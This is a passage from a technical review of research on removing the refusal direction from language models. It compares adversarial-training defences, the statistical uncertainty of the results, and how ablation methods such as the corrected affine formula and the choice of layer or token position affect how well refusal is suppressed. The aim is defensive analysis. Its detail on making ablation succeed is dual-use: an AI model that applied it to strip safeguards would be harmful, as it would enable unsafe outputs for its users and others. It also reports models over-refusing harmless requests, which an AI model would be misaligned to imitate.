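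When each model's own refusal vector is removed, the embedding AT model refuses 17.7 percentage points more often than the baseline model. When the baseline vector is removed from both, the gap is only 3.7 points. About four fifths of the embedding AT model's apparent resistance therefore comes from the weakness of its own vector. Its refusal is still easy to suppress by removing a single direction, and removing the LAT vector lowers its refusal rate to 13.65%. The difference in means computed from its own activations is a poor estimate of that direction.

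Testing the two remaining combinations would show whether the embedding AT vector is weak in every model. If it were as weak in the baseline model as in its own model, removing it would leave the baseline refusing about 34% of requests, compared with 20% after removing the baseline's own vector. A much lower rate would mean that the vector works poorly only in the embedding AT model, perhaps because refusal in that model's later layers depends on other information.

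### How certain the differences are

The LAT and baseline models' intervals overlap under their own vectors. Overlap is only a rough guide, and it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of two refusal rates, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side. The next table applies this to the published figures.

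| Comparison | Difference in refusal (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LAT vector instead of baseline vector, baseline model | −9.6 | −14.0 to −5.2 |
| LAT vector instead of baseline vector, embedding AT model | −10.4 | −15.1 to −5.7 |
| LAT vector instead of baseline vector, LAT model | −8.8 | −13.8 to −3.9 |
| LAT model instead of baseline model, baseline vector | +5.4 | +0.3 to +10.5 |
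| LAT model instead of baseline model, LAT vector | +6.2 | +2.0 to +10.3 |
| Embedding AT model instead of baseline model, baseline vector | +3.7 | −1.4 to +8.7 |
| Embedding AT model instead of baseline model, LAT vector | +2.9 | −1.1 to +6.9 |
| LAT model instead of baseline model, each with its own vector | −3.5 | −8.2 to +1.3 |

The LAT vector is stronger in all three models, by a margin well outside sampling error. The LAT model's advantage when the same vector is removed from each model is less certain, and Abbas and colleagues call the improvement "not definitive". Embedding AT has no established advantage in that comparison. The data also do not establish that the LAT model is more vulnerable than the baseline to its own vector, although the abstract presents this as a finding.

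These intervals may be too wide, because all the models answered the same 520 requests. If two models tend to refuse the same requests, comparing them request by request gives a more precise estimate. If the LAT and baseline models' outcomes had a correlation of at least about 0.5, the 3.5-point difference would be outside sampling error. Abbas and colleagues published only totals, so readers can't make this comparison from the paper.

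The paper also gives no refusal rates before ablation, so readers cannot tell how much refusal each vector removed. If the baseline model had refused every request before ablation and the LAT model had refused 83%, each would have kept about a fifth of its refusals after ablation with its own vector, and the LAT model would be no more vulnerable than the baseline. A lower starting rate is plausible if the LAT adapter's training included undesirable text. It is equally possible that LAT made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, which would explain its higher refusal rates after ablation with a shared vector. Refusal rates on harmless requests would help to rule this out.

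When a model did not refuse a request, it presumably gave a harmful answer in some cases and nonsense in others, but the paper doesn't separate the two for ablation with the layer 14 vectors. The LAT vector would therefore seem better at suppressing refusal if it disrupted the models more than the baseline vector did, even without producing more harmful answers.

### A comparison on Llama 3 8B

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) measured how often models gave harmful answers before and after removing the refusal direction, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They used 400 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges. The original Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 10.4% of requests before removal and 53.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 7.4% to 36.5% with CAT, the embedding method of Xhonneux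 and colleagues, and from 3.3% to 45.0% with the LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues.

Embedding AT again held up best. The LAT model did better than the original model, whereas in Llama 2 it did slightly worse than the baseline when its own vector was removed. The two studies differ less than these results suggest, because the LAT model gave fewer harmful answers before removal. Removal raised its rate of harmful answers by 41.8 points and the original model's by 42.9, so the LAT model's lower rate after removal mostly reflects safer behaviour in general, not resistance to ablation.

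Yu and colleagues also included the control that Abbas and colleagues lacked, a model fine-tuned on the same refusal data as CAT but without perturbations. In Llama 3 8B, the control's harmful-answer rate after removal was 50.8%, close to the original's 53.3%, so CAT's perturbations seem to have helped in that model. In Mistral 7B, the control scored 70.0% and CAT 67.2%, both well below the original's 85.6%. In Gemma 7B, the control did better than CAT, scoring 44.2% against CAT's 64.4% and the original's 92.8%. Ordinary refusal training can therefore account for most or all of the resistance that seems to come from embedding AT when the trained model is compared only with the original. The same could be true of both adapters in the Llama 2 study.

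Neither study replicates the other. CAT and the released LAT model were both trained against targeted adversaries, while the Llama 2 adapters were trained against untargeted ones. Yu and colleagues also did not swap vectors between models, so their results can't show whether CAT weakened the vector or strengthened the model.

### One training run per method

The confidence intervals in the Llama 2 study account only for the choice of test requests. Abbas and colleagues trained one adapter with each method. Training again with another random seed might have given different rates, and testing more requests would not measure that variation.

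Chang and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much seeds matter. They took one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset. They then gave every model the same safety training under two seeds, which changed only the order of the training examples, and measured how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse requests wrapped in jailbreaks. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%.

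All three Llama 2 models share one pretraining run, which removes the two largest sources of variation. The remaining sources are the order of examples and any randomness that adversarial training adds. The study's percentages show that two runs of one method can differ in their overall refusal rates even when the model and data are the same. However, we can't use them to estimate how many points to expect for Llama 2, especially since the study used jailbreaks instead of ablation.

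Chang and colleagues also found that models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same requests. Their failure rates on individual requests had a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. If Llama 2 behaves similarly after ablation, retraining would have more effect on how often a model refuses than on which requests it refuses, and a request-by-request comparison would be useful.

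LAT can be unstable. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained each of several defences against removal of the refusal direction with three seeds, and reported that seed instability often pushed LAT models towards refusing nearly every harmless request. They used targeted LAT, so the untargeted adapter may be more stable. Even so, a gap of 5 or 6 points between single runs is weak evidence about the method. The LAT vector's advantage is larger and appears in three models, but that vector also comes from a single LAT run, so the result doesn't show whether vectors from other LAT runs would have the same advantage.

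### The search for relocation across layers

To test whether refusal had moved to another part of the network, Abbas and colleagues ablated each layer's vector at that layer and compared the refusal rates. Ablation was most effective at layer 14 in all three models. They concluded that LAT doesn't substantially redistribute refusal across layers.

This layer-by-layer sweep makes it unlikely that the embedding AT model's resistance comes from refusal moving to a different layer. It also shows that perturbing layer 4 during training did not move the most effective layer closer to layer 4.

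In the LAT model, ablation at layers 2 and 3 made every response invalid, and ablation at layer 4 produced a very high rate of invalid responses. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the perturbations at layer 4 might explain the anomaly there but have no clear explanation for the two earlier layers. Training also updated the weights of those layers, so it could have had an effect there, but this doesn't explain why the effect was so severe.

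Counting only refusals would make layers 2 and 3 of the LAT model look like excellent places to suppress refusal, because the nonsense the model produces after the edit contains no refusals. Brugere and colleagues therefore also penalize each layer according to how much the edit changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. They add this penalty to the share of harmful requests that the model still refuses, and choose the layer with the lowest total. The penalty would be large for layers 2 and 3.

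The position of the peak also only partly shows where refusal happens. Later layers can restore the component after it is ablated at one layer, so a single-layer sweep measures how much refusal depends on what passes through that layer and isn't restored afterwards. Refusal could become much more distributed across layers while layer 14 remained the most effective single layer to ablate.

The 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B compared three ways of ablating refusal on 100 harmful requests, after a sweep identified layer 12 as the most effective layer. Removing the layer 12 vector at every layer made the model comply with 97% of the requests. Removing each layer's own vector at that layer also gave 97%, and doing so at every layer except 12 gave 98%. The remaining "refusals" under the first two methods were keyword-matching errors, so both methods suppressed refusal completely. Refusal information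 was available at many layers, and removing it from layer 12 specifically was unnecessary.

That does not show that the layers hold independent copies of the refusal signal, because the residual stream carries forward whatever layer 12 adds, and ablation at layer 13 can remove the same component. Skipping one layer out of 32 is a weak test when its neighbours have similar vectors. A stronger test would leave out a whole block of layers, or ablate only the layers before or after the peak. Running these tests on the three Llama 2 models would show whether LAT had made refusal more redundant across layers, which cannot be inferred from the position of the peak.

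The layer 12 vector did stand out on a finer measure, a score based on the model's preference for refusal words, where lower values mean less tendency to refuse. Removing the layer 12 vector everywhere lowered the score to −3.67, while removing each layer's own vector lowered it to −0.98. A layer can therefore supply an unusually effective vector without being essential to refusal. The same may be true of layer 14 in Llama 2. The sweep is stronger evidence that layer 14 is the best place to obtain a vector than that the model decides to refuse there.

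Redundancy can also exist within a layer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a training method that repeatedly identifies a refusal direction, then trains the model to refuse with all the directions found so far removed from its hidden states. This encourages the model to develop another, independent direction each time. Ablating a single vector at each layer of such a model would understate refusal throughout the network, because other refusal directions in the same layers would remain intact.

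Refusal could also move between token positions or between the parts of a layer. Abbas and colleagues took all their vectors from the last token of the prompt. Brugere and colleagues found that, in an undefended Llama 3.2 1B, a vector from the final token gave a harmfulness score of 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one from the token before it gave 0.763. If embedding AT shifted the clearest refusal signal to a neighbouring token, the final-token vector would be weak at every layer, and a sweep over layers would not find the better vector.

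Another group in 2026 fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with different training objectives. The components that most affected refusal changed from attention heads to MLPs, but the strongest effects stayed in the late layers under every objective. Ablating the residual stream after a layer removes the combined output of its attention heads and MLP, so it can't detect this change.

### Why zero is not a neutral setting

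Abbas and colleagues used the standard ablation formula, which sets the component along the refusal vector to zero. This assumes that a zero component means no refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that this need not be true. A network's typical activations can lie far from the origin, and harmless prompts can have a large positive or negative component along the refusal direction.

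In the earlier two-dimensional example, the component along r̂ was 7 for the average harmful prompt and 2 for the average harmless one. Ablation sets both to 0, which is 2 units below the usual harmless level. To make a harmful prompt resemble a harmless one, the component should go to 2. If μ is the mean activation on harmless prompts, the corrected formula is

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀμ

The added term restores the average harmless component, so the harmful mean (5, 5) moves to the harmless mean (2, 1), which stays where it is. Plain ablation moved both means to (0.8, −0.6), which might not resemble any normal activation.

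The offset can change the result of an ablation test. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component exceeds 4.5, and training then lowers every activation's component by 9 while the later layers adjust their threshold to match. Harmful prompts now average −2, harmless prompts average −7, and the threshold is −4.5. The difference in means is still 5, and the model makes the same decisions as before. Plain ablation sets every component to 0, which is below the original model's threshold but above the trained model's. The original model therefore stops refusing, while the trained model refuses harmful and harmless requests alike. The trained model would seem fully resistant to ablation, although both models represent refusal in the same way.

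A large shift in the other direction could leave zero so far below the normal range that the model produces nonsense. Yu and colleagues saw performance fall significantly when they zeroed the component in small early experiments, and they used the corrected formula to measure the effects of removal. When they plotted the components in two models, harmless prompts were not centred near zero along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B, but were noticeably closer in Gemma 2B. They suggest this may be why Arditi and colleagues, who worked with the Gemma model, did not report the same loss of performance.

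The problem is probably modest for ordinary Llama 2. When Marshall and colleagues applied plain ablation to a recurrent language model, the model produced gibberish, while the corrected method gave coherent answers. They inspected the activations and concluded that plain ablation was too strong an intervention in that model, "unlike in Llama 2". But they did not examine an adversarially trained Llama 2, and an adapter could shift the average component without changing the difference in means. Such a shift could explain part of the LAT model's 5-to-6-point advantage under a shared vector. It could also explain the invalid responses at layers 2 and 3, if zero lies far outside the LAT model's normal range there.

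Brugere and colleagues' results suggest that the offset may matter more after LAT. Averaged over eight undefended models, harmfulness was 0.455 after plain ablation and 0.462 after the corrected version. For the LAT models, it was 0.436 after plain ablation and 0.043 after the corrected version. If giving the component its usual harmless value were enough to make a model treat a request as harmless, the corrected version should have suppressed refusal in the LAT models too. That it didn't suggests that refusal in those models also depended on something other than this component, and that plain ablation worked partly by pushing activations to unusual values.

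The offset may not account for the whole difference, because the two methods in the benchmark also read activations at different points, one before a layer and the other after it, and the layer was selected separately for each. Yu and colleagues' result also conflicts with the offset explanation. They used a corrected formula on a released LAT model, and the model still gave harmful answers to 45.0% of requests. However, they applied the correction with a separate vector at each layer, while Brugere and colleagues selected one layer for each attack, and the models and judges also differed.

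This can be checked for the three Llama 2 models by measuring the average harmless component along each vector at each layer, then repeating the seven ablation tests with the corrected formula. If the LAT model still refused more than the baseline when a shared vector was ablated, and the early-layer responses became coherent, then its resistance would be real and the nonsense at layers 2 and 3 would be an effect of the zero point.

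## Theory and controlled training experiments on why refusal concentrates

Abbas and colleagues measured refusal only after training, so their results don't show why training produced the geometry they found. A simple linear model suggests that latent perturbations could make refusal more concentrated, but only under assumptions that a real network may not meet. Experiments on a small language model give better evidence that the wording of refusals in the training data affects concentration. When all the refusals begin the same way, refusal tends to be concentrated and easy to ablate.

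### A linear model of latent perturbations

Suppose the layers after the perturbation compute a refusal score from the hidden state h using a fixed vector w, the readout. The score is wᵀh, and the model refuses when it exceeds a threshold. A perturbation δ of length at most ε changes the score to

wᵀ(h + δ) = wᵀh + wᵀδ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, wᵀδ cannot fall below −‖w‖‖δ‖. It reaches that limit when δ has length ε and points directly against w, that is, when δ = −εw/‖w‖. The worst-case score is therefore

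min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of wᵀ(h + δ) = wᵀh − ε‖w‖

In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful prompts had an average component of 7 along r̂ and harmless prompts had 2. Let w = r̂, so that ‖w‖ = 1, and put the threshold halfway between them, at 4.5. With ε = 3, the worst perturbation lowers the average harmful prompt's score from 7 to 4, and the model complies. Doubling both w and the threshold doesn't help, because it also doubles the effect of the perturbation. The score then falls from 14 to 8, still below the new threshold of 9. But if the earlier layers raise the harmful component from 7 to 9, the worst-case score is 6 and the model refuses. Adding 2 units at right angles to w instead would leave the worst-case score at 4.

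A larger signal along w also makes the difference vectors more concentrated. The two example pairs each had a component of 5 along r̂ and 2 or −2 across it, so the first direction explained 25/29, or 86%, of their squared length. If the component along r̂ grows to 7, that share rises to 49/53, or 92%, and the stable rank falls from 1.16 to 1.08.

Ordinary training also favours a larger component along w, but this effect soon weakens as the component grows. With the standard loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score minus the threshold, the gradient that increases s has size 1/(1 + eˢ). For the average harmful prompt, s is 2.5 without a perturbation and −0.5 under the worst one, so the gradient sizes are 0.08 and 0.62. The perturbation makes the gradient about eight times as large, and the gradient under perturbation remains substantial until the signal is large compared with ε.

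This model is an illustration, and several of its assumptions are doubtful for Llama 2. It treats the readout as linear and fixed, whereas LAT also updates the later layers, which could simply lower the threshold, to 3 for example. The language model would then refuse the harmful prompt under the worst perturbation, but it would also refuse more harmless prompts, because they would be only 1 unit below the threshold. The linear model also puts no limit on the signal's size. Llama 2 rescales the residual stream before each attention block and MLP reads it, so a larger refusal signal helps only if it grows relative to the rest of the vector.

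Letting the readout change can reverse the prediction. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 5 units along each of two perpendicular directions. The gap between them is 5 for a readout along one direction and 5√2, or about 7.1, for a readout along the diagonal. The adversary needs a longer perturbation to close the larger gap, so training could favour using both directions. If every harmful prompt differs equally along both, the differences still lie along one line, the diagonal, but they spread over two directions if some prompts differ mostly along one and some mostly along the other.

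The fixed-readout version would explain the modest rise in the first component's share under LAT, but not the much larger rise in the second component's share. That larger rise could come from training that recruits a second signal, but it could also come from the unmatched prompts or a few unusual pairs.

Embedding AT need not have the same effect, because no layers come before the embeddings. Only the lookup table does, and it gives each token the same vector in every request. The token "kill" has one embedding whether a user asks about killing a person or a frozen program, so the table can't add a refusal signal to the first request alone. The later layers have to provide the robustness, and they can do so by becoming less sensitive. If s(h) is now a nonlinear score, a small perturbation can lower it to approximately

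s(h) − ε‖∇s(h)‖

where ∇s(h) is the gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes with h. Training can reduce the gradient at the embeddings without enlarging the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at layer 14. The contrast with LAT is only one of degree. LAT at layer 4 leaves 28 later layers that can adapt in the same way, but it also lets a few earlier layers combine information from several tokens before the perturbation arrives.

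### A theory of embedding perturbations

Fu and Wang studied embedding AT with a model simple enough to solve. The model performs in-context learning, working out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each input contains N example pairs (x, y) and a final x whose y the model has to predict. A hidden linear rule, different for each input, produces y from x. The model is a single layer of linear attention (attention without its usual nonlinear step) preceded by an embedding matrix that maps each x to a vector.

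During training, an adversary shifts the embedding of each example by at most ε to make the prediction as wrong as possible. At test time, the attack instead changes the last M raw examples by at most ρ each, before the model embeds them. These examples stand in for a jailbreak suffix.

The loss for this training problem is hard to minimise exactly, so Fu and Wang minimised an upper bound on it. They also assumed a particular starting point for the weights and an embedding space with no more dimensions than the input. If σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, the error under attack satisfies

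error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The O notation hides constant factors. With four singular values all equal to 1, the fraction Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) is 4 when ε = 0, 2 when ε = 1 and 0.24 when ε = 2. If one of the four is 3 instead, the fraction at ε = 1 is 42. The bound is therefore lowest when the training budget is large and no singular value is much larger than the others.

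These figures hold the singular values fixed while ε changes, but training with a larger ε could change them too. The last term, O(1), also doesn't shrink as ε grows. The solution that Fu and Wang derived suggests why. For one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and a large number of examples, it reduces to

prediction = (correct answer) × σ² / (σ² + ε²)

With σ = 1, the model predicts half the correct answer when ε = 1 and a tenth of it when ε = 3. A model that always predicts nearly zero is hard to attack because its output barely changes with its input. The nearest equivalent among chat models would be one that refuses nearly everything.

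Fu and Wang used the bound to design ER-CAT, a version of CAT that also penalises variation among the embedding matrix's singular values. On Llama 2 7B, GCG attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time against the original model, 23.6% after CAT and 15.6% after ER-CAT. A judge model rated the two trained models' ordinary answers similarly. However, ER-CAT also weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT, and Fu and Wang did not test the lower weight without the penalty. Varying the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on the two models tested. ER-CAT's improvement over CAT may therefore have little to do with singular values.

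The theory's singular values describe the embedding matrix, not the differences between harmful and harmless prompts deep inside the network. Because the theory covers a model with only one attention layer and doesn't include refusals, it does not predict whether embedding-space adversarial training should concentrate refusal, spread it or move it.

### Repeated openings and the rank of the training signal

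The concentration of refusal in ordinary chat models can be explained without perturbations. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets traces it to the first token of the refusals used in training. Many of these refusals begin with the same word, often "I", so training pushes the activations for very different harmful requests in much the same direction.

To see why, consider the activation h from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. Each token k in the vocabulary has an output vector uₖ, and the model gives k a high probability when uₖᵀh is large. If the refusal in the training data begins with token r, the loss is −log pᵣ, and its gradient with respect to h is

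∇L = Σₖ pₖuₖ − uᵣ

Gradient descent pushes h towards uᵣ and away from the average output vector, weighted by the model's current token probabilities. When every refusal begins with "I", uᵣ is the same for all of them, so the pushes differ only through those probabilities. The pushes have a low stable rank unless the probabilities vary a great deal between requests.

Labunets proved a lemma about the training targets themselves. Build a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per vocabulary token, and put a 1 in each row in the column of the refusal's first token. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are at right angles, and the squared singular values are simply the counts of each opening. With N refusals, of which c_max begin with the most common token, the stable rank is

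N / c_max = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common first token)

If all 80 refusals in a dataset begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If they use 16 openings five times each, it is 16. If 40 begin with "I" and the other 40 each begin differently, the dataset contains 41 openings but the stable rank is only 2, because adding rare openings raises it little while one opening remains dominant.

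The lemma describes the targets, but the refusal vector comes from activations several layers earlier, so Labunets also bounded how much the stable rank of the gradients can change as they pass back through the network. If a layer transforms every example's gradient with the same matrix, and that matrix stretches some directions at most κ times as much as others, the stable rank changes by at most a factor of κ². The bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. With κ = 1.5, it allows eight layers to change the stable rank by a factor of more than 600. Real transformer layers also transform the gradients of different prompts differently, so the change in stable rank has to be measured.

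The measurements used OLMo-2-1B, an open chat model with 16 layers and one billion parameters. Labunets first checked whether training steps push activations along the refusal direction. For each harmful prompt, he took one tiny training step on the first token of an answer, recorded how the activation moved, and reset the weights. Steps towards refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The agreement was partial, since at layer 7 the main direction of movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign.

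The next experiment used a fixed model and 80 fixed harmful prompts, and paired the prompts with refusals drawn from 1 to 16 different openings. The stable rank of the gradients rose overall with the number of openings. It levelled off quickly at the last layer but was about 2.3 times as high at layer 7 (range 1.9 to 2.5 over the nine settings). Varied openings therefore change the gradients that training would apply in the middle layers, where refusal vectors are most effective.

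A second experiment on the fixed model varied the prompts instead. Labunets chose nine sets of 80 harmful prompts that the model refused. The dataset's responses to each set began with between 1 and 16 different tokens. In sets with more distinct first tokens, the harmful activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating the refusal vector increased harmful answers by less, though the corresponding change in refusal was slight. This result is harder to interpret because the model itself began its refusals in far fewer ways than the dataset did. Prompts whose responses begin differently may also cover more varied subjects, which could raise the stable rank even if the wording of refusals had no effect.

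The fine-tuning experiment avoids that problem by keeping the prompts the same and changing only the refusals. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy's training refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, spread almost evenly across the questions. By the lemma, the targets' stable ranks were 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. To compare models that refused about equally often, he used the first checkpoint of each that refused at least 60% of the questions.

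More openings gave a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and ablation removed fewer refusals. The largest drop in refusal rate that ablation caused at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. If these rates refer to the 40 training questions, the drops are 22 and 15 questions. The effect is sizeable, but it comes from a small test on one small model.

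The effect of ablation also varied with training time, peaking when the refusal rate first reached its maximum and then declining with further training on the same text. Two models trained on the same refusals for different lengths of time could therefore differ in how well they resist ablation.

The experiment also can't distinguish a model that relies on several refusal directions from one whose difference in means is a poor estimate of a single direction. Labunets removed only each model's own vector and didn't swap vectors between models. In Llama 2, swapping showed that most of the embedding AT model's apparent resistance came from its weak vector. Removing several directions at once from the model with 16 openings would show whether the added directions protect it.

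The three Llama 2 models are weak evidence for the pattern. Stable rank is lowest for LAT and highest for embedding AT, and the refusal rates after ablation of each model's own vector follow the same order, but two unrelated measures would rank three models the same way one time in six. The order of the refusal rates is also uncertain, because the LAT and baseline rates are within sampling error of each other. The match disappears when the shares given in the early write-up are used.

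The two studies also compute stable rank from different matrices. Abbas and colleagues paired each harmful activation with a harmless one and subtracted the harmless one, while Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from every harmful one. The paired matrix therefore also includes the variation among harmless activations. Suppose the difference in means has a squared length of 100, and the activations in each group vary around their mean by an average squared distance of 50, spread thinly over many directions. Labunets's matrix would then have a stable rank of about 150/100 = 1.5, and the paired matrix about 200/100 = 2. Adversarial training could change the paired figure just by changing how much harmless activations differ from one another. The Llama 2 results are consistent with Labunets's explanation but are only a weak test of it.

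### Longer refusals without an adversary

If the wording of refusals affects how well they survive ablation, changing the wording should make a larger model more resistant without adversarial training. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat and two smaller Qwen 2.5 models in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing the refusal direction by editing the weights.) They fine-tuned each model on 4,289 harmful requests paired with long refusals written by GPT-4o, and on 5,711 ordinary requests with answers. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines the request, and then gives an ethical reason.

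New refusal vectors were computed from each trained model at every layer and token position. The vector used for each model was the one whose removal lowered refusal most while at least 70% of the responses stayed coherent. The table gives the results on 550 harmful questions, along with each trained model's MMLU scores before and after ablation.

| Model | Original model: refusal after ablation | Extended-refusal model: refusal after ablation | Extended-refusal model: coherent responses after ablation | Extended-refusal model: MMLU before → after ablation |
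|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

Refusal stayed above 90% in all three models. After ablation, the original models remained fully coherent, but about a tenth of the extended-refusal Llama model's responses did not. Training alone lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The loss of coherence affects attackers rather than ordinary users, who receive the model without ablation.

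The refusal scores may overstate how often the models refuse. The judge, another language model, sorted responses into safe and unsafe, and nonsense could count as safe. Even if every incoherent Llama response was counted as a refusal, about 82% of all responses would still be coherent refusals on this measure, compared with 20.7% for the original model. A harder problem is that the trained models begin with a neutral overview. A model that stopped there, or continued with harmless general information, could be judged safe without refusing. A second safety classifier gave similar scores, from 89.3% to 94.6%, but it also judged safety rather than refusal.

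Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the resistance to the longer text, which they say spreads the refusal signal over many dimensions. Labunets's lemma suggests how this could happen, because the first token now varies with the topic. An answer about email spoofing, for example, begins with words such as "Email spoofing" instead of "I cannot". A simpler possibility is that the model settles on refusing only after the overview. At the end of the prompt, where the refusal vector comes from, the model is about to describe the topic whether or not the request is harmful. If so, the vector would miss much of the refusal signal, even if that signal occupied few dimensions.

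The researchers didn't measure stable rank or remove several directions together. As evidence for the dispersed signal, they report the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations at the final layer. Ablation reduced this distance by 26% in the original Llama model and 18% in the extended-refusal model. But after ablation, the extended-refusal model had the smaller distance, 61 compared with 83, while refusing more than four times as often. This distance alone therefore can't explain why the model still refuses.

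The experiment also lacks a control trained on the same harmful requests with short refusals. In Yu and colleagues' study, ordinary refusal training alone roughly halved the rate of harmful answers after ablation in Gemma 7B, so some of the gain here may come from additional refusal examples of any length. But the 72-point increase in Llama 2 is much larger than that earlier effect, so the new wording probably contributed.

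This matters for studies of LAT because every form of adversarial training also trains the model on some text. Llama-2-7B-chat's own refusals are repetitive, and nearly all the examples Abu Shairah and colleagues show begin with "I cannot provide". If the LAT adapter's training data contained refusals with other openings, or answers that deflect a request instead of declining it, that text alone could have changed the refusal geometry. Embedding AT only partly controls for this, even if both adapters used the same data, because the perturbations could affect how quickly each model learned the text.

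Counting the first tokens of the refusals that the three Llama 2 models give before ablation could help show, without further training, whether wording explains the difference between the models. If "I" begins 95% of the baseline's refusals and 60% of another model's, for example, the lemma gives target stable ranks of 1.05 and 1.67 for training on those refusals, which would make wording a plausible explanation. If the shares are nearly equal, first-token wording is an unlikely explanation.

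### Adversarial training on text

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, tracked refusal directions during adversarial training instead of comparing finished models. They studied R2D2, which perturbs text rather than embeddings or hidden states, so their results bear on latent methods only indirectly. R2D2 keeps a pool of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, improves some of the suffixes with GCG at each training step, and trains the model to respond with a fixed refusal. That refusal always starts with the same token, so by Labunets's lemma, the targets have the lowest possible stable rank.

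The researchers trained Mistral 7B for 500 steps with R2D2 and, for comparison, with ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. At five checkpoints, they computed difference-in-means vectors at many layers and token positions and selected the best "refusal-control carrier". They considered only vectors whose ablation left the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. From these, they chose the one that best moved harmless activations towards the harmful group when added and harmful activations towards the harmless group when removed.

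The table shows R2D2's results. The fixed attacks are suffixes generated once and reused at every checkpoint, while the new attacks are optimised against each checkpoint. The safe requests come from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Training step | Fixed GCG attacks that succeeded | New GCG attacks that succeeded | Safe requests refused | Layer of the best vector |
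|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | not tested | 100% | 24 |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 23 |
| 100 | 0% | not tested | 100% | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 0 |

Up to step 100, the model trained with R2D2 resisted every attack but also refused every safe request. On a separate set of 60 ordinary prompts, the step-50 model gave no helpful answers. As the model became more useful, it became easier to attack. Measuring robustness only at step 50 would therefore have given the opposite impression from measuring it only at step 500, and studies of LAT usually examine only one checkpoint.

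The best vector moved from layer 24 to layer 0 between steps 100 and 250. This is only weak evidence that refusal itself moved, although the shift resembles the relocation that Abbas and colleagues looked for and did not find in Llama 2. The best vector's score fell from 1.84 to 1.13, and the part measuring how well adding the vector imitates a harmful prompt fell from about 0.97 to about 0.20. Late-layer vectors could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, but the limit on side effects made them less suitable, leaving a much weaker vector at layer 0 as the best remaining choice. Ordinary fine-tuning also moved the best vector to an early layer by step 50, so adversarial training isn't necessary for the change.

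Lan and colleagues found no sign that refusal had spread over more dimensions. Their measure of effective rank differs from the threshold count described earlier. It uses the explained variance pₖ of each component:

effective rank = exp( −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ )

Two components with shares of 95% and 5% give a value of 1.22. The measured values stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 under both kinds of training, and the first component always explained at least 95% of the total.

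These figures don't contradict Labunets's results or the changes in Llama 2, because the rows of this matrix differ from those in both earlier analyses. Each row is the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts at one layer and token position. The effective rank therefore shows whether these averages point the same way across the network. Averaging removes any variation between prompts, so this measure could have missed it if R2D2 had made different harmful requests rely on different directions. Longer vectors also count for more, so a few layers with large activations could keep the effective rank near 1 even if the directions varied in other layers.

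How far the directions rotated during training did not predict robustness. At step 500, the largest angle between the current and starting three-dimensional subspaces was 43° for R2D2 and 53° for ordinary fine-tuning, yet the fixed attacks succeeded more than twice as often against the ordinary fine-tuned model. A large change in the refusal direction after LAT would therefore not be evidence of better protection.

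In the later R2D2 checkpoints, ablating refusal directions made the model refuse more, when it should have made it refuse less. At step 500, removing the best vector at layer 0 cut the success of the fixed attacks from 25.0% to 0.3% and raised refusals of safe requests from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing three directions at that layer stopped the fixed attacks completely, but the model then refused 96.8% of safe requests. At step 50, where the best vector was still in a late layer, removing three directions ended the refusals only by making every response to the ordinary prompts empty or nonsensical.

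Ablation at layer 0 may damage the optimised suffixes, because the layer is close to the input and the suffixes depend on exact tokens. This could explain the failed attacks but not the additional refusals of safe requests, which have no suffix. Another possible explanation is that Lan and colleagues used plain ablation, which sets the component to zero, and zero lies on the refusing side of its normal range. Repeating the test with the corrected formula would help to decide between these explanations.

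## Why a refusal vector from a latently trained model works better on other models

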